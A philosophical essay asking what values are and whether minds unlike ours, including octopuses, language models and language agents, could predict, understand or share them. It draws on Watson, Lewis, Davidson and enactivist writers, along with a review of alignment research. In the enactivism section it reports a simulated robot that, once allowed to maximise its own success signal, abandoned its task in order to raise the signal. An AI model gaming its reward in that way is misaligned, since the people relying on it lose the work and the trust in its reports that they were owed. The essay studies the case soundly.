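# What Values Are and Whether They Can Be Communicated Between Very Different Minds

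## What a value is, and three things that passing one on could mean

A value is something that a person or group treats as worth pursuing, protecting or respecting, and as giving reasons for action. Honesty, a friendship and the survival of a language can all be values. Philosophers have long argued over what it is to treat something this way and what doing so depends on. A related question is whether a mind built very differently from a human one could know what people value, understand why they value it, or come to value it too. Some theorists hold that a value is defined by a role it could play in any mind. Others tie values to a living body, to practices that people learn together, to variables in a mind's model of the world, to reason, or to the history of the human species.

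We can test all of these views on one modest value, not humiliating people. A head nurse who holds this value sees a junior nurse draw up the wrong dose in front of a patient. She corrects the dose without comment and speaks to the junior nurse about it later, in private. She would do the same if nobody could find out, she thinks less of colleagues who mock their juniors, and when asked why, she talks about what ridicule does to a person.

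### Values, desires, preferences and norms

A desire is an inclination to bring something about, whether or not one approves of it. At the end of a bad week, the head nurse may long to make a fool of the junior in front of the whole ward. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) describes a squash player who is losing shamefully and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The player wants to injure his opponent even though he sees no value in doing so, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

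A preference ranks one option over another and need not include a reason. The head nurse prefers private correction to public correction, as do a colleague who fears complaints and another who finds scenes tiring. In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Smith (1989) distinguishes mere dislike from moral disapproval. People who grin constantly annoy him, but he would happily lose the distaste if someone gave him a method and a motive. Moral disapproval is different, in his view, because it includes the thought that the other person is making a mistake. (Smith goes on to argue that this thought makes sense only if reason itself requires moral concern, which many philosophers reject.) The head nurse would presumably refuse a pill that stopped her minding when people are ridiculed.

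A norm is a rule that a group expects its members to follow. A hospital may have a norm against reprimands at the bedside, and staff can obey it out of habit or fear. Habit can even feel like conviction. Watson imagines someone who was raised to avoid divorce in all cases and still recoils from it, although he sees no justification for staying married. People with such attitudes often use moral language and feel guilt, but Watson denies that this amounts to valuing anything, because acculturation alone sustains the attitude.

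An evaluative belief is a belief that something is good or bad. A surgeon who humiliates people may sincerely believe that doing so is bad and still feel no motivation to stop. Philosophers disagree about how close such a belief comes to valuing.

### What valuing consists in

In 1975 Watson held that to value something is to judge it good, and that this judgement is itself a source of motivation. A person's values are the principles and ends that he would put forward, in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life. What a person values and what moves him must overlap a good deal, since someone who never felt any inclination to act on an alleged value would not really hold it. But a person can still be moved to act against her values, as the head nurse is when she loses her temper. *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala 2017) recounts that Watson had withdrawn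 part of this account by 1987, having decided that judging something good is not always connected with motivation.

Harry Frankfurt had looked for the answer in desires about desires. A person has what he called a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to move her to act, as when the head nurse wants to act from concern for the junior rather than from spite. Watson objected that a second-order desire is only one more desire, and that adding it to the conflict does not explain why it should count as her own more than the others do. Frankfurt had foreseen the difficulty and appealed to a "decisive" commitment that ends the series. Watson replied that the explanation then came from the commitment, and that the desire's being higher-order added nothing to it. In later writings Frankfurt made caring central. Someone who cares about a thing has a stake in it over time, and gains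 or loses as it does well or badly.

David Lewis also used higher-order desires, but for a different purpose. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999), a reprint of his contribution to the 1989 symposium in which Smith took part, defines values as the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value a thing is to desire to desire it. The theory reduces facts about value to facts about human psychology, and he admits that it comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been valuable if our dispositions had been different. What counts as a value therefore depends heavily on who "we" are. Lewis lists this among the questions his definition has to answer, and it is especially pressing when the other mind is not human.

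Samuel Scheffler's account of 2010 combines several of these ingredients. Kubala sets out its four conditions for valuing something for its own sake:

- a belief that the thing is good, valuable or worthy;
- a susceptibility to a range of emotions about it, depending on the situation;
- a disposition to experience those emotions as merited;
- a disposition to treat considerations about it as reasons for action.

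The head nurse meets all four conditions, while the surgeon meets only the first. In *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, Scheffler applies the last condition to personal relationships. On his account, valuing a relationship partly means treating the other person's needs and interests as reasons that one would not otherwise have had.

These accounts disagree about Kubala's example. Rafael thinks professional sport is worthless because the players earn too much, the rivalries turn violent and the spectators waste their time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European championship, he gets caught up in it. He watches the matches in pubs, learns about the German players, is frustrated when Spain scores in the final, and finds his frustration entirely fitting. When asked whether following football is a worthy pursuit, he still says no. Kubala concludes that Rafael values football without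 believing it valuable. By Watson's 1975 standard he does not value it, because he would never name it as part of a good life, and he also fails Scheffler's first condition. On an account based on caring, though, he seems to value it. On Lewis's account, the answer depends on whether he wants to keep wanting to follow football, which the story leaves out.

A defender of Scheffler can say that Rafael values the excitement of the tournament, or that he implicitly believes football has worth. Kubala suggests watching what he does once the tournament is over. The only evidence for the implicit belief would be the emotions and motives it was supposed to explain. This is a good reply, though it is easier to accept for a harmless pastime than for a moral matter. Consider a drill instructor who calls talk of recruits' dignity empty, yet winces when a colleague jeers at one of them and finds an excuse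 to take the boy aside. An observer who went by the instructor's feelings and conduct would put humiliation near the top of the list of things he minds, while one who went by his stated beliefs would leave it off.

### When two minds hold the same value

Even if we agree on what valuing is, two questions remain. The first is what makes a value the particular value it is, and so what makes two minds' values the same (individuation). The second is what a value is based on, such as a need, a feeling, a practice or a reason (grounding).

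We could test whether two people share a value in at least four ways. Suppose the ward's manager never humiliates anyone either, because nurses who are ridiculed resign. If having the same object is enough, he and the head nurse share a value. If the value must play the same role in choice, they may seem to share it for years and differ only when ridicule would do the ward no harm. If it must involve the same feelings, they don't share it, because she is deeply embarrassed for the victim and he is not. They also don't share it if it must rest on the same reasons, since she cites the victim and he cites staff turnover.

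Elizabeth Anderson's view supports a demanding combination of these tests. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, reports Anderson's claim that valuing something is subject to distinct standards for perception, emotion, deliberation, desire and conduct. For example, parents who love their children feel proud when the children achieve something and alarmed when they are in danger. A warm feeling towards the children would not be enough on its own.

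Watson's example of eating suggests how a value can be grounded. People value eating partly because they enjoy it, and they enjoy it because they get hungry. Without appetite, that part of the value would disappear. The value of not humiliating people might similarly rest on the pain of shame, or on people's concern for their standing with others. It might instead rest on practices that determine what counts as an insult, or on a reason that binds any rational being. If its basis is part of what makes it the value it is, a mind without that basis cannot hold it. If not, two minds could hold the same value on different grounds, much as two people can believe the same thing on different evidence.

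How much this matters depends on how far the minds differ in cognitive architecture, which is how a mind's inputs, memory, learning process, drives and means of action are organised. A human needs food, warmth and rest, spends years growing up among people who praise and shame them, and remembers a single continuous life. An octopus also has to keep itself alive, but most of its nerve cells are in its arms, it tastes with its suckers, and it grows up without parents and lives mostly alone. A language model is a computer program that its developers train on huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and then adjust further, often using people's ratings of its answers. It has no metabolism, and in a conversation it works from numerical settings fixed in training, the text it is given, and any stored notes its developers provide.

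Whether such a program has a body depends partly on the definition. *Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) counts as embodiment any medium through which a system can interact with an environment. A language model that operates other software would arguably qualify, since the definition doesn't require a body that can starve. Minds therefore can't be placed on a single scale of distance from humans. The octopus is closer to people in having a life to protect, but the language model shares their vocabulary of insult and apology.

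### What AI researchers have meant by "values"

Value alignment is the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked what idea of value research on this task relies on. They started from four papers, each with more than 1,000 citations, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two team members read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines value and whether it treats values as preferences or principles.

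The review found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, yet 90% treated them as measurable. Most (82%) used preferences as a proxy for values, while 9% started from principles, and 91% did not specify whose values they meant.

The substitution leaves out the reasons for a choice. In the usual procedure, a language model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person or another model picks the better one. If the rater rejects an answer that mocks the user, the record contains the ranking but not whether the rater objected to cruelty, a factual error or length. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues more generally against treating preferences as basic.

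The 79% is less reliable than it looks. Smart and colleagues report about 85% agreement between annotators overall, but 75% on whether a paper defines value. Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.22 on that question and 0.47 on preferences versus principles. The four starting papers also come largely from one line of work, the training of AI systems on human feedback, so a sample of papers citing them was likely to lean towards preferences. The finding is good evidence about that line of work, which has been very influential, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

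Some writers had already drawn these distinctions. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI system might align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. The ward manager might ask an AI assistant to write a message to all staff about a nurse's mistake that makes fun of her.

An assistant that follows **instructions** writes the joke. Gabriel warns of this risk with the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. An assistant that follows **intentions** works out that the manager wants to prevent the mistake from happening again, and writes something better suited to that. But intentions can be bad, and he may want to hurt her. An assistant that follows **revealed preferences**, those his behaviour shows, writes more sarcasm because he seems to like it. Gabriel objects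 that people prefer things that harm them, that some want to see others suffer, and that people who have had little come to expect no more. For example, a nurse ridiculed for years may no longer show any preference against it.

**Informed preferences** are those the manager would have if he were rational and knew the facts. Following them would correct for his not knowing that the nurse is about to resign. It would not correct for malice because, as Gabriel notes with reference to Hume, someone can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing any end. **Interests** concern what is objectively good for someone, and humiliating a rival might be good for the manager's career. Gabriel makes the same point with theft, which can benefit a person even though he isn't entitled to the benefit. An assistant that aligns with **values** does what it morally ought to do, as an individual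 or a society defines this, and here it would presumably decline to write the joke.

Gabriel defines values, roughly, as facts about what is good or bad and what ought to be promoted. Values in this sense differ from what people treat as worthy, because people can be wrong about such facts. But he points out that, in practice, an AI system would have to align with beliefs about value, which are closer to what people treat as worthy.

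### Predicting, understanding and sharing

Passing a value on to a system could mean that the system can predict it, understand it, or share it. A system can predict a value if it can forecast what the value's holders will choose or say. It understands the value if it can tell which choices the value supports in new cases and why its holders care about it. It shares the value if it is motivated by that value for its own sake.

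Prediction can succeed without understanding. A program using past complaints might forecast quite well which remarks on the ward will lead to a grievance. But if the staff mocked a slow and anxious nurse by presenting a trophy for speed, with applause, the program would rate the occasion as friendly because no word in the speech had ever appeared in a complaint.

A person can understand a value without sharing it. A skilled bully knows which joke will hurt, and in front of which audience, and he uses that knowledge to choose the joke. He could even explain why it hurts. Kubala cites a gentler example from Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, in which someone judges the Icelandic sagas valuable without any emotional investment in them. He thinks this is perfectly ordinary, because people have limited time and feeling and so can value far fewer things than they can recognise as valuable. So someone can sincerely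 agree that humiliation is bad without sharing the value. Sharing a value doesn't guarantee much understanding of it either. A small child may be unable to bear seeing a classmate laughed at and still miss every subtle case of humiliation.

In *What does it mean to have a value?*, a set of lecture notes, Moore and Gottlieb ask whether a system that accurately reproduces people's moral judgements also needs to make judgements of its own. They suggest one reason to think it does, which is that people deciding how to act have to reason their way to a verdict rather than forecast it. Van Lier and colleagues count a system as sharing values only if it is an artificial moral agent, meaning that it would follow moral standards by its own choice. They doubt that anyone can build such an agent at present, and add that its values might differ from ours.

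How a value is passed on may also matter. LaCroix argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. If so, the language model has an advantage over the octopus, whatever bodily traits the octopus shares with people.

Watson, by contrast, thinks that someone with no appetite for food and drink could not fully understand the value most people attach to dining. If humiliation is like dining in this respect, a mind that had never cared how it looked to others would always miss something about humiliation, however well it could talk. The bully is not a counterexample, because although he lacks the value, he very likely knows from his own experience what humiliation feels like.

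## The view that a value is a role any mind could fill

Watson thought that a person with no appetite would miss something about dining. A functionalist would first ask what appetite does. An empty stomach causes hunger. Hunger, together with the belief that there is soup in the fridge, sends a person to the kitchen, and eating ends the hunger. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of what typically causes it, what it typically causes, and how it combines with other states. What the state is made of matters only if some materials cannot support those causes and effects.

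We can treat the head nurse's value in the same way. It is triggered when she sees someone about to be ridiculed. Combined with her belief that the patient can hear, it keeps her quiet at the bedside. It also leads her to go to the office at four o'clock, because she believes the junior nurse will be alone then, and it makes her think less of colleagues who mock their juniors. For a functionalist, holding the value means being in a state with these causes and effects. In her case the state is presumably some pattern of connections between nerve cells, but on this view a state of an octopus's brain or of a computer with the same causes and effects would be the same value. A different architecture therefore doesn't in itself prevent a mind from holding the value, though some architectures may be unable to support a state with such a complicated role.

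This looks circular, because the role of a desire involves beliefs and the role of a belief involves desires. Lewis dealt with the problem by defining all the mental terms together, as Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation*. Lewis started from folk psychology, the principles people tacitly use to explain and predict one another. We write these principles down, replace every mental term with a blank, and look for the set of states that comes closest to filling all the blanks. "Belief" and "desire" refer to states in that set, provided the match is close enough.

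Most of this work concerns desire, and a person can desire something without valuing it, as Watson's squash player showed. A functionalist can respond by adding requirements to the role, such as Lewis's higher-order desire or Scheffler's four conditions. The emotions on Scheffler's list are the hardest of these to describe purely by what they do.

### Three accounts of desire, applied to language agents

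Functionalists still have to say which role makes a state a desire. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask whether language agents have desires under each of the main proposals. Language agents are programs that wrap a language model in software for observing, remembering and planning. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a written backstory that includes a job, relationships and goals. The program stores the resident's observations as English sentences. The language model picks out the important memories, draws general conclusions about the resident's values and relationships, and writes a plan for the day. One resident, whose backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, met everyone in town, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into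 the plan.

Dispositionalism defines a desire by what an agent is disposed to do. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner has desires by this definition. Some dispositionalists also require conscious experience. On the hedonic theory, a creature desires something only if it would take pleasure in its seeming to be true, so an agent without experiences would have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we can conceive of someone who acts from duty and takes no pleasure in it.

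Interpretationism is the view that a mind has whatever beliefs and desires the best interpretation of it assigns to it. Daniel Dennett counts any system as a believer if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that, without the goal of a party, little would unify the planner's long series of conversations.

Representationalism requires more internal structure, since it holds that a desire is an internal representation with the right content and causal powers. Jerry Fodor required such states to have meanings we can assess against the world, to cause things, and to mostly fit the ordinary generalisations about belief and desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the sentences in a resident's memory clearly meet these conditions, and remark that the agents' "language of thought is English".

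The case is weaker here than for the other two accounts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that literal meaning requires certain kinds of intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, the plans a resident writes for itself fail Fodor's first condition, although a backstory written by a human might still meet it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models do satisfy key conditions of several leading theories of representation. The party's success cannot settle this dispute, which is about what goes on inside the model.

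Suppose a developer writes "You desire that nobody be humiliated" into a Smallville resident's backstory, and the resident then stops jokes made at other people's expense. According to Stalnaker and Dennett, and perhaps Fodor, the resident has that desire. But if the developer changed the line to its opposite, the resident would presumably start humiliating people just as diligently, and nothing in it would resist the change. The head nurse would refuse a pill that reversed her desire in this way. A functionalist can treat resistance to such changes as one more part of the role, which a programmer could try to supply.

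### Davidson's argument that interpretation requires shared values

Donald Davidson drew a much stronger conclusion from interpretationism. He imagined an interpreter who arrives among people knowing nothing about their language, beliefs or desires. She notices that they say "es regnet" when it is raining. She can't tell what the words mean without knowing what the speakers believe, and she can't tell what they believe without knowing what the words mean. Davidson called her task radical interpretation.

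The interpreter starts from the principle of charity, whose two parts Lillehammer describes in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*. First, she must find the speakers largely coherent, so that someone who thinks Harry is a bachelor also thinks he is unmarried, and people generally pursue what they want in light of what they believe. Second, she must take them to be responding to the same features of the world as she does. If they accept a certain sentence only when the moon is full, she assumes that they are right about the moon and that the sentence means that the moon is full. Davidson thought that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about a speaker's beliefs. Charity is therefore a condition on having beliefs at all, not just a useful method for discovering them.

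He then extended the argument to values, roughly as follows:

1. Two people disagree about the worth of something only if they have the same thing, and the same aspect of it, in mind.
2. What a person's desires and values are about depends on what causes them.
3. An interpreter can identify those causes only among things that also affect her, and she has to assume that they make the other person want broadly what they make her want.
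4. So any creature that we can interpret shares many of our values, and we can make sense of its disagreements only against that background.

Davidson also expected people's basic values to converge if they understood one another fully and were right about all the non-evaluative facts. If the argument works, any mind whose speech we can understand already shares some of our values, whatever it is made of.

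Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, objects to the third step. Beliefs about the moon tend to vary with the moon, so an interpreter can use the moon to decode them. Desires do not track the world in this way, because their function is to change it. For example, people often want rain most when there isn't any. An interpreter has to find desires indirectly, by asking which ones would make a person's conduct reasonable given his beliefs. For this she needs to agree with him about the facts, but she does not obviously need to want what he wants. The objection seems right, so Davidson needs another reason to think that values must be shared.

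Lillehammer accepts Davidson's picture of the mind for the sake of argument and finds that it yields only basic and mostly formal shared values, such as consistency and taking all the evidence into account. Davidson himself put fairness and justice far from this core. Lillehammer adds that communists, libertarians and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice, but that this does little to help people caught between them. People who know the same facts can still apply a value concept differently, because deciding whether it applies may require a value judgment. Two wards might both condemn humiliation but disagree about whether a mocking speech at a leaving party counts.

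### The Uggles

*Uggles and Muggles* (Lenman 2010) describes imaginary creatures that challenge Davidson's view, although Lenman was arguing against Ralph Wedgwood's theory of normative thought. The planet Ug has two species. Huggles feel pain but have no language. Uggles have language, reason well about facts and about how to achieve their ends, and love torturing Huggles more than anything else. They admire one another's inventiveness at it, and they remain enthusiastic however much they reflect on it. They avoid killing off the Huggles because life would then lose its purpose. One Uggle tells another that he ought to bash a Huggle harder because it will hurt more.

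We can easily follow this advice, so Lenman concludes that we can understand creatures even when their values differ greatly from ours. Ludwig describes a human case, in which a group of sociopaths settles on an island and their descendants gradually lose most of our moral vocabulary. Ludwig thinks visitors could still interpret the islanders, but would find that the two groups shared only norms of prudence and evidence.

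A defender of Davidson can reply that the Uggles have more in common with us than their hobby suggests. They prefer effective means to useless ones, admire skill and dedication, plan for the future, and treat the fact that something is admirable as a reason to do it. We rely on these similarities when we translate their word as "ought". Charity applies to the whole pattern of a creature's attitudes, so a few of them can be very strange. Lillehammer makes this point about Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a person who wants a saucer of mud. Even that desire might be intelligible in someone whose other attitudes were coherent.

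The defender can also ask how Uggles treat each other, which Lenman hardly describes. Ug has a university and a philosophy book, and creatures that run a university probably tell one another the truth most of the time and care what their colleagues think of them. An Uggle lecturer with feeble technique could be humiliated in front of his students, and a considerate professor might wait and correct him in private, so she could hold the head nurse's value towards other Uggles.

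Robert Myers, whose work Ludwig discusses, defends Davidson differently, by basing the argument on beliefs about what there is reason to do instead of on desires. The usual argument for charity should apply to these because they are beliefs, and Myers holds that a person's desires as a whole are sensitive to them. An interpreter would then be able to recognise the Uggles' word for "admirable" only if the Uggles were mostly right about what is admirable. Ludwig answers that we can identify a word as evaluative by how it guides action, whatever its users apply it to. That does seem to be how we understand the Uggles.

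The reply based on shared background is the better of the two, but it saves Davidson's argument by making it much weaker. A mind we can interpret must be fairly coherent and must care about getting what it wants. It may well treat its own kind according to values we recognise, but it could still regard us as the Uggles regard the Huggles.

### Lewis's version, and what readers get wrong about it

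Interpretationism also has trouble with mental states that never show in behaviour. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, imagines a walker who notices a rabbit, gives no sign of it, and forgets it by the end of the walk. The walker believed that there was a rabbit ahead, but nobody watching could have known. Values can be hidden in the same way. A clerk might be willing to lose his job to stop a public humiliation and never happen to witness one. Byrne argues that the interpreter would need to know what people would have done in a huge number of situations that never arose, and ordinary observation can't tell her that. He also worries that if the ideal interpreter is an idealised human, the view seems to imply that no creature could have beliefs and speak a language that humans were unable to interpret.

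*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the problem in Lewis's 1974 paper on radical interpretation as working out a system's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the physical facts, whereas Davidson's version starts from facts about the system's behaviour. Lewis's version therefore fits well with mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of AI systems.

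Lewis's subject is a man called Karl. Under a principle of rationalisation, we should give Karl beliefs and desires that make sense of what he does. Under a principle of charity, we should also suppose, as far as we can, that he shares our basic values and learns from evidence in a similar way, so that differences between his desires and ours come from differences in belief. If Karl jeers at new recruits, we should first consider whether he thinks ridicule will toughen them. We should conclude that he enjoys humiliating people for its own sake only if that explanation fails.

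Lewis later described the paper as "too behaviouristic", and Elliott argues that many critics attack a theory Lewis did not hold. Lewis thought that beliefs and desires are real inner states that cause behaviour, and that we identify them by the role they normally play in members of Karl's kind. Karl can therefore want fame even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that desire. His experiences, options, beliefs and desires all constrain one another, and we solve for them together, so we can begin without first establishing what he sees or what he takes his options to be. Lewis also did not want to make Karl out to be as rational as possible, since ordinary people expect one another to be only moderately rational. Nor did he need a theorem showing that Karl's preferences alone fix everything Karl believes and wants.

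Elliott's remaining correction matters most for values. What Karl believes and wants depends partly on what he would do if he had different evidence. Someone can be afraid of clowns even if the circus never comes to town. Lewis used a simplified model to make this precise. A function *P* assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and a function *U* assigns each of them a number for how desirable it is. The desirability of an action *a* is the average of *U* over the worlds in which the agent does *a*, weighted by their probability:

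*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*w* | *a*) × *U*(*w*)

When the agent receives evidence *e*, *P* changes to *P*( · | *e*) and *U* stays the same. A pair of functions fits an agent only if, for every possible sequence of evidence, the agent would then do something that *V* ranks at least as high as the alternatives.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose that the dose gets corrected either way, and that the head nurse's *U* is 10 if nobody is humiliated and 0 if the junior is. She thinks a word at the bedside has an 80% chance of humiliating him, and a talk in the office a 10% chance. Speaking now is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she waits. If she then learns that the patient is asleep and nobody else is in earshot, the chance of humiliation at the bedside falls to 5%, speaking now is worth 9.5, and she speaks. A nurse who cared only about obeying a rule against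 bedside reprimands would still wait. Both nurses would wait on an ordinary day, so only their responses to new evidence distinguish them.

Different pairs of functions can still fit the same agent equally well, a problem that later formal proofs make more precise. Lewis therefore added what he called principles of humanity, including a presumption against attributing bizarre basic desires, such as a craving for a saucer of mud. Elliott stresses that these principles mainly break ties between interpretations that fit equally well. They would not stop us from recognizing the Uggles' cruelty, because no kinder set of basic values would fit their conduct nearly as well.

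The reference to Karl's kind is hard to apply when Karl is not human. Humans have similar brains, so it makes sense to ask what a given brain state normally does in them. A language model's kind is much less clear. It could be all running copies of that one model, or all models of similar design. A state might normally play a different role in each group, in which case the model's desires would depend on which group we chose.

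### How finely to describe the role

All these theories must describe the role, and a description can be too coarse or too fine. A cold room puts a thermostat into a state that turns on the heating. If that is enough for a desire, the thermostat wants the room to be warm. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Dennett's answer is that a system has beliefs and desires only if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. This test excludes the thermostat, but it is less helpful with a language agent, because which explanation is better may depend on how much of the program the explainer understands.

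The opposite approach, psychofunctionalism, uses the science of human cognition to define the role. It may deny desires to language agents simply because their internal workings differ so much from ours, and critics following Ned Block have called it chauvinistic.

Timothy Schroeder's theory, from his 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire*, is a good test because we can read it as describing either a role any mind could fill or a feature of human biology. Schroeder rejects the view that a desire is just a disposition to act. Desires also affect pleasure and learning, and he takes their connection with learning to be fundamental. On his account, to want something is for one's representation of it to count as a reward, meaning that the representation helps produce a signal that drives a particular kind of learning. In humans, the signal depends on cells that release dopamine.

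Read coarsely, the theory covers any system whose representation of an outcome produces a signal that strengthens whatever led to that outcome. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it learns nothing. A simple program that learns noughts and crosses by recognising its own wins might. The Smallville party planner probably doesn't, even though it is one of the clearest cases of desire on Stalnaker's definition. It stores new memories, but planning a successful party does not change the settings of the language model it runs on. Training did change those settings, sometimes in response to people's ratings, but the model's own representation of an outcome need not have produced those ratings. So the same agent probably has desires under one theory and lacks them under the other, although both theories define desire by its role.

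If Schroeder's theory is specified in enough detail to include the dopamine cells and their connections, it covers people and probably dogs. It very likely excludes octopuses, because their brains evolved separately and have a very different layout. With enough further detail, the theory would cover only human brains.

The value of not humiliating people runs into the same problem. Suppose a hospital's messaging program sends every notice of a mistake privately and blocks messages that contain mocking words. The program responds to signs of ridicule and prevents humiliation, so on a coarse description of the role it holds the head nurse's value. Hardly anyone would accept this. A fine description might include blushing on another person's behalf and the reward signal when the junior nurse looks relieved. That would exclude the program, but it would also exclude a nurse who has protected juniors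 from ridicule for thirty years without ever blushing on anyone's behalf.

A reasonable description lies in between. The state should respond to forms of ridicule that are new to its holder, such as the trophy for the slow nurse. It should affect conduct when nobody is watching and when kindness requires sacrifice, lead its holder to criticise others, and resist attempts to remove it. A language agent could in principle have a state like that. But functionalism alone doesn't settle whether embarrassment on the victim's behalf belongs on the list. Lewis would have us consult folk psychology, but, as Elliott notes, he thought it gives few definite answers about unusual cases. If the embarrassment does belong there, and only a living body can produce it, a functionalist must agree that a mind without such a body cannot hold the value.

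## The view that values depend on a living body

A functionalist can leave open whether the head nurse's value requires a living body, but enactivists think all value begins with one. Enactivism is an approach in cognitive science that explains mind and meaning through what living things do to stay alive. On this view, things can matter to a system only if its own survival is at stake.

### From staying alive to having values

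Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, start from Kant's contrast between artefacts and organisms. A watch has a purpose, but the purpose belongs to the person who made it or wears it. An organism's parts produce and maintain one another, and their joint activity has the goal of keeping the organism in existence. Kant thought that people cannot help seeing organisms as purposeful, but that nobody can know whether they really are. Weber and Varela hold that the purposes are real, and that biologists' work on self-organisation supports this. With some later additions from the same school, the argument runs roughly as follows:

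1. A living thing exists only as long as it keeps rebuilding itself. A cell's chemistry makes the membrane that holds the cell together, and without the membrane the chemistry would stop. Enactivists call this self-production autopoiesis.
2. Self-production can fail. Some conditions therefore help the cell and others threaten it, whatever an observer thinks of them.
3. A living thing that detects this difference and acts on it encounters a world that has significance for it. A bacterium swims towards sugar, which counts as food only because of what bacteria need. Enactivists call this sense-making.
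4. Human values are elaborations of the same concern. Weber and Varela call our "Yes!" to our own continued existence the "mother-value of all values".

Much of this view comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that metabolism distinguishes living things from nonliving ones. Unlike a stone, which lasts by staying as it is, an organism lasts by exchanging matter with its surroundings, and it would be dead if it ever kept exactly the same matter.

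A candle flame also keeps its shape while matter passes through it, and nobody thinks that anything matters to a flame. In *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007) narrow the third step to exclude it. They argue that sense-making requires an organism to monitor its own state, notice when it is drifting towards the limit of what it can survive, and act to correct this, rather than merely withstand disturbances. Their account allows for mistakes, such as a bacterium swimming towards saccharin as it would towards sugar.

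Weber and Varela go further than the argument requires when they attribute a subjective perspective to even the simplest forms of life. They rely on Jonas, who argues that we feel our own wish to go on existing and recognise the same striving in a bacterium that flees a harmful chemical, because "life can only be known by life". This is open to the charge of anthropomorphism, since the chemical could be bad for the bacterium, and the bacterium could avoid it, without experiencing anything. But if Jonas is right, a mind that has never been alive could not fully understand what living things value, however much it read about them.

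### Why an installed value does not count

Di Paolo and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that the concern has to grow out of self-maintenance and that a designer could not simply install it. Suppose an organism's genes contained the rule "food is good". A mutation could then change the rule to "poison is good", and poison would be a positive value for the mutant until it died. They find this absurd. Poison is bad because of how the whole organism works, and a mutation could make it good only by producing an organism that thrives on it. They compare this to a patient who takes more and more of a drug until his metabolism relies on it, so that he would now die without a dose that would kill most people.

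The thought experiment does not distinguish what is good for an organism from what the organism treats as good. Poison would still be bad for the mutant, but the mutant would pursue it, much as the bacterium pursues saccharin. If a value is something treated as worth pursuing, it can be bad for whoever holds it.

Di Paolo and colleagues make a better case with a simulation. An algorithm that imitates natural selection produced a two-wheeled robot with two light sensors, which steered towards lamps and also gave out a signal of how well it was doing. The signal simply rose with activity in the left sensor and fell with activity in the right. It was accurate because the robot approached each lamp with the light passing in and out of the right sensor's range, then circled the lamp with only the left sensor lit. When the researchers let the robot's steering change to maximise the signal, the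 robot soon stopped approaching the lamps and avoided them in a large circle, which produced a higher signal.

The signal had tracked success only while the behaviour around it stayed the same. But Di Paolo and colleagues admit that such a signal can keep its meaning in a robot with rigid wiring and a narrow task. The simulation therefore shows how an installed value can fail, but it doesn't establish that the signal was never a value.

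Di Paolo had earlier simulated a robot without a value module. Its artificial neurons adjusted their connections to keep their activity within a target range, and artificial evolution selected for this stability as well as for approaching light. When he swapped the left and right sensors, the robot at first moved away from the light, then gradually learned to approach it again, although its evolution had not included this change. Di Paolo and colleagues present this as a minimal case of a value that emerges as a system conserves its own organisation. But the experimenter had selected robots partly for approaching light, so a designer still decided what would be good for them.

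The fourth step of the enactive argument, from survival to human values, is the least secure. Smoking matters a great deal to a smoker but does not help them survive, and the body of someone who has deliberately taken an overdose still works to stay alive. Di Paolo and colleagues therefore reject the idea that every value derives from metabolism. On their definition, a situation has value to the extent that it helps or threatens a fragile, self-sustaining process that gives something an identity. Metabolism is one such process, and the nervous system may support others, as may a person's life among people who talk about one another. Di Paolo and colleagues leave open how these different identities make up one self, and whether any of them could generate values without a living body.

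### Feeling, and giving a damn

Every organism has to keep variables such as temperature, water and blood sugar within limits, a process called homeostasis. According to the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, a mind registers how well this regulation is going through feelings. Thirst feels bad because the body is short of water, and drinking feels good as the shortage ends. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), which Damasio co-wrote, gives a more abstract version. A state has positive valence if the system's prospects of staying intact are improving, and negative valence if they are getting worse. This account can be narrower than the enactive one, because a bacterium might make sense of sugar without feeling anything.

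The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the problem with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". *AI's Indifferent Intelligence*, a blog post from July 2026, takes up the line and describes current systems as very good at finding means to goals but indifferent to whether the goals are worth pursuing. Haugeland's line fits enactivism well, but that doesn't show he was talking about bodily need.

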